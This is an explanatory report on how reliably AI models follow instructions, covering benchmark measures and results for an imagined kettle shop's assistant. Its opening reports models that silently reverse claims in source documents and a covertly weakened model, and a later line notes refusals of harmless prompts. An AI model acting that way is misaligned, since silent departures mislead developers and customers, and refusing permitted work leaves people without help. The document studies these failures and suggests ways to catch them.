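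Models sometimes silently override their instructions when working with source documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which attributes the behaviour to alignment training, asked models to work from documents containing claims they were likely to dispute. GPT-4o was instructed to report only what the document stated, but it sometimes stated the opposite with no disclaimer. Other departures would at least alert a careful reader. One reply kept a claim that nuclear energy is essential for addressing climate change but added "purportedly" and "claims". For a business that summarises contracts or complaints, a reversed claim is the worst of these failures, because the summary looks complete and nobody has a reason to open the original.

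A lab can also weaken a model's answers by policy. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had covertly limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for AI research, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. To a developer, such a limit would look much like the model silently overriding an instruction.

Under both labs' published rules, a model should not silently drop an instruction. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that can't follow an instruction should say so and follow the rest. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, but Claude must be open about declining and must not pass off a watered-down result as its best work. The documents differ more in how they justify departing from an instruction. OpenAI relies chiefly on its ranking of instructions, although the October 2026 revision leaves more room for judgement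 in cases the instructions don't cover. Anthropic relies more on Claude's own values and compares the developer to a fairly trusted employer, whose odd instructions deserve the benefit of the doubt if they could have a legitimate business reason. An instruction to include a slogan would normally qualify, and if Claude still had doubts, it could leave the slogan out of the description and tell the shop.

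An automated product may leave no room for such a message. The shop's assistant must write nothing outside its JSON object, which has fields only for the message and the products. A remark to the developer would break the format or reach the customer. The developer can add an optional field called "changes" to the schema and tell the model to record there anything it left out or altered. Software can then send any reply that uses the field to a person. The model could still change something and leave the field empty, so someone would have to compare a sample of the replies with the requests.

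## From average scores to success every time, 2025 to 2026

Most published scores are averages over many prompts, but each customer gets only one reply. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model follows every instruction in a prompt, and whether it would do so again if given the same prompt.

Suppose a system prompt has ten instructions and failures are independent. A model that meets each instruction 95% of the time will meet all ten 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per instruction, it will meet all ten 90% of the time, and at 99.9%, 99% of the time. A shop that uses the model to answer 1,000 messages a day would send about 400 faulty replies a day at 95%, 96 at 99% and 10 at 99.9%. A four-point gain on a leaderboard, from 95% to 99%, therefore removes about three quarters of the faulty replies.

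Treating outcomes as independent is a fair approximation for different instructions in the same reply, as the test of prompts with up to 12 constraints showed, but a poor one for repeated attempts at the same task.

### Failures that recur

In MultiVerse, the test of agents that work across simulated services, Yang and colleagues ran each task three times for every model and harness and found a mean success rate of 49.2%. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, agents would succeed all three times in 12% of cases (0.492³) and at least once in 87%. They actually succeeded all three times in 32.9% of cases and at least once in 65.6%.

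In about a third of cases the agent succeeded every time, in another third it never did, and in the rest the result varied. Two runs of the same model on the same task under the same harness disagreed 21.7% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard and runs were independent, they would disagree about half the time, so failures cluster in particular tasks. Nearly all the tasks are possible, since at least one attempt succeeded on 394 of the 396.

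Some of the clustering comes from pooling strong and weak models, but it also appears within each model. The third column below is the cube of the second.

| Model | Mean success | All three runs, if independent | All three runs, observed | At least one run, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 68.6% | 32.3% | 59.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | 27.8% | 52.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.0% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 77.6% |
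| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.4% | 13.6% | 34.8% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 11.9% | 26.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18.7% | 0.7% | 5.6% | 35.1% |

GPT 6 Astra failed all three runs in 23% of cases and had mixed results in 17%. Retrying would mostly help in the mixed cases, and only if the developer could tell that the first attempt had failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3 have similar averages, but Gemini's rate of succeeding every time is eight points higher, while Kimi's rate of succeeding at least once is four points higher. Which model is better depends on whether someone can pick out the successful attempt.

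A failure that happens every time is easier to manage than an occasional one because it shows up in the first test, and the developer can then give the task to ordinary code or to a person. A failure that happens once in 50 runs has an 82% chance of being missed in ten test runs (0.98¹⁰), so customers will probably find it first.

Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. Switching from the simple loop to a commercial-style harness altered the outcome in 24.7% of comparisons, only three percentage points more than running the same set-up again. If the shop's developer rewrites the system prompt, runs each test message once and sees a fifth of the results change, the new wording may not be the cause. Averages vary less between runs. MultiVerse's overall success rate moved by less than one point, although with about 100 tasks, the rate for one model under one harness often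 varied by five points or more.

### pass@k, pass^k and reliable@k

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits code because a developer can test every attempt automatically and keep one that works. But pass@k is a poor measure for a support assistant, which may refund the wrong customer before anyone checks its work. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

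If a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal c/n, the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, and pass^k falls or stays level.

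In τ-bench's simulated shop, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% eight times in a row. If the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, the second figure would have been about 2%, so here too the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The scores may also have been too generous, because the marking checked only the final state of the database and whether the agent had told the customer the required facts. An agent could pass after issuing a return without the confirmation that the shop's policy required. GPT-4o is now an old model, but developers still use the measure.

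In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed reliable@k to test what happens when customers word the same request differently, which repeating one prompt doesn't show. The model attempts each of k slightly different versions of a request once, and the case counts as passed only if all k replies pass.

Suppose the kettle shop's developer tests two requests, each in two wordings, and marks whether the products come back in price order.

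| Request | Wording | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | "What kettles do you have under £50?" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Kettles | "Which kettles cost less than £50?" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Toasters | "What toasters do you have under £50?" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Toasters | "Which toasters cost less than £50?" | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Eight of the 12 attempts passed, so the ordinary success rate is 67%. Three of the four prompts passed at least once, which makes pass@3 75%. Two passed on all three attempts, which makes pass^3 50%. For reliable@2, the developer takes only the first attempt at each wording. The kettle request passes in both wordings and the toaster request doesn't, so the score is 50%.

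The two stricter measures give the same result here, but for different reasons. The second kettle wording failed on the second attempt, so reliable@2 did not count the failure. The first toaster wording gets full marks under pass^3, although a customer who uses the other wording gets a jumbled list every time.

### Small changes in wording

In a pilot on word limits, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts from IFEval and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Each limit had "at least", "at most" and "around" versions, making 10,944 prompts for one small model, Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many cases fail. The looser limit can't have made the task harder, because any reply of 600 words or fewer also meets it.

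They then built IFEval++, which gives each of IFEval's 541 cases nine new versions alongside the original. A language model wrote three versions of each of these kinds:

- Rephrasing. "Write a blog post" about getting a good night's sleep, with at least 400 words, becomes "Write a blog-style article" with the same minimum.
- An added distraction. The prompt also requires plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still marks only the 400 words.
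- A changed constraint or task. The post must now have around 450 words. If the constraint has no setting to change, such as a reply in JSON, the task changes instead.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and every one scored lower when it had to pass all ten versions. The first two columns of figures below give scores for the original prompts and for the full set. In the last three, a case counts as passed if the model handled the original and all three versions of one kind.

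| Model | Original only | All ten versions | Rephrasing | Distraction | Changed constraint or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

GPT-5 had the highest score and the smallest relative fall, 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest, 61.8%. Both had more trouble with distractions than with rephrasing, even though the added requirement was compatible with the original and didn't count towards the mark.

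These drops are smaller than they would be if failures were independent. A model with a 95.9% chance of passing each of ten equally hard prompts would then pass all ten 66% of the time. GPT-5 passed all ten 78% of the time, so its failures were again concentrated in certain cases. The ranking of models also changed. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th when a model had to pass all ten versions.

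Some of the new versions could be faulty, and one impossible version is enough to fail a whole case. Dong and colleagues argue that GPT-5 couldn't have scored 78.4% if many were faulty, but up to 21.6% of cases could still contain a faulty version, which is more than the 17.5 points that GPT-5 lost. Their better evidence comes from using a second model to look for faulty versions. Given the marking code, it caught 898 of 900 that they had spoiled on purpose.

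### Remedies and what they cost

The most effective remedy was to generate several replies and keep one that passes a check. With three replies to choose from, Qwen3-4B handled all ten versions more often than Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the open models, did with one reply. The gains levelled off at about 12 replies. The developer pays for every reply, including rejected ones, and needs a check, which is easier to write for price order than for a ban on mentioning support. The score also rises without the model becoming more consistent, because only one of the replies has to succeed.

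More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5 mini, but it hurt Qwen3-32B.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, and its score on the ten versions fell slightly. When they trained it on varied versions of IFEval prompts, the score rose above 45%. However, the training and test prompts were based on the same 541 originals, and the researchers removed only exact matches, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those originals.

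They also tried to predict which wordings would fail, so that developers could avoid them. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 was hardly better than guessing, as was measuring how predictable the prompt was to the model. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state did better. Given one prompt that the model would follow and one that it wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly about 76% of the time. Developers who use a model through an API can't use this method because they can't see the model's internal state.

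Measuring reliability takes more testing, since IFEval++ requires 5,410 replies from each model instead of 541. A shop with 200 test messages could limit the extra testing by writing variants only for the messages where a mistake would be serious.

### Easy questions asked sixteen times

IFEval++ tested models that are now a year or more old. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests current models and combines repeated attempts with varied wording. It has 544 short prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that need the same skill, though the answer may differ. In one family, the model lists the colours of certain letters in a photograph of coloured lettering.

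Models attempted each prompt six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all of 16 attempts right, four at each prompt in the family. On a measure like this, the results in the kettle shop's small table would score zero, because each of the two requests has a wording that failed at least once.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
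| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on single attempts and average 85.8% when every attempt must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on single attempts and by 29 points when every attempt must succeed. About four of those 29 points come from refusals, because refusing one harmless prompt can make its whole family of prompts count as failed.

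Repeating a prompt and varying it revealed different failures. GPT-6.2 Astra passed all four attempts at the same prompt 97.5% of the time, almost as often as it passed a single attempt, so its rare failures were nearly always on prompts that it failed consistently. But failing one prompt was a weak predictor of failing the other three in its family. Among the top 12 models, the family score was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would have been if failures on the four prompts were independent, and in most families with any failure, the model failed just one prompt.

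This suggests that developers using one of the strongest models should spend most of their testing budget on new wordings rather than repeats, while those using weaker models need both. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts where its results varied.

The prompts are easy, but not trivial. Four people attempted each original prompt without a calculator or search engine, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its original. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining originals, which is below the leading models' scores for a single attempt. Nobody measured whether people could get all 16 right.

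Only 18 of the exam's 136 families (13%) test how well a model follows directions. Thirteen of these test obedience to strict prohibitions or format rules, and the other five test sorting. By contrast, 58% of the families include an image, and about 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. The 92.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra would obey the shop's rules.

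The nearest published figures cover 40 text-heavy families, which include arithmetic and string editing as well as constraints and sorting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 16 attempts 98.3% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 83.3% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how models follow standing instructions, because every prompt was a single message with no system prompt, tools or earlier conversation. Kelly and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for the finding that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

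The results on reasoning are more useful to a developer whose product handles only text. Raising reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased the family score by an average of 28.5 points on constraints and 21.6 on sorting, but by only 1.9 on counting objects in images. On the group of 40 families, GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 57.2% to 98.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5%. Over the whole exam, Astra's hidden reasoning grew from an average of 14 tokens a prompt to 204, while Carbon's grew from 29 to 6,616, although the two companies count tokens differently.

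### Prompts chosen because models fail them

Humanity's First Exam uses prompts chosen because models got them wrong, so like MultiChallenge and MultiVerse, it makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they applied a similar rule to the variants with seven models. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a reader. When a family had one variant too many and none was faulty, they dropped the one that models passed most often.

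Kelly and colleagues accept that the exam is not a sample of everyday use. They reply that 16 of the 18 models came out after prompt collection had ended, so nobody chose the prompts to make those models fail. They add that models do about as well on the original prompts as on the variants.

The first part of the reply is stronger because it makes the comparison between new models fairer, though a new model may share its predecessor's weak spots. Models from different companies often failed the same prompt, and 15 of the 18 failed one variant about spatial reasoning. The second part doesn't answer the objection, because the originals and the variants were both filtered for prompts that models failed. Future versions may have the same bias. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes for more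 tasks that leading models still fail.

IFEval++ is better evidence on this point, because Dong and colleagues kept new versions of prompts if they were valid, regardless of how models responded to them. GPT-5 still lost 17.5 points. But IFEval's constraints are artificial, so that figure isn't a failure rate for real customers either.

A developer can get such a rate by testing a random sample of real messages instead of the difficult ones people remember. If a model handles 300 sampled messages without failing, the developer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of messages like these, since a model with a 1% failure rate would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A shop that receives 1,000 messages a day could still send up to ten faulty replies daily. To rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000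 messages without a failure, and would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the system prompt.
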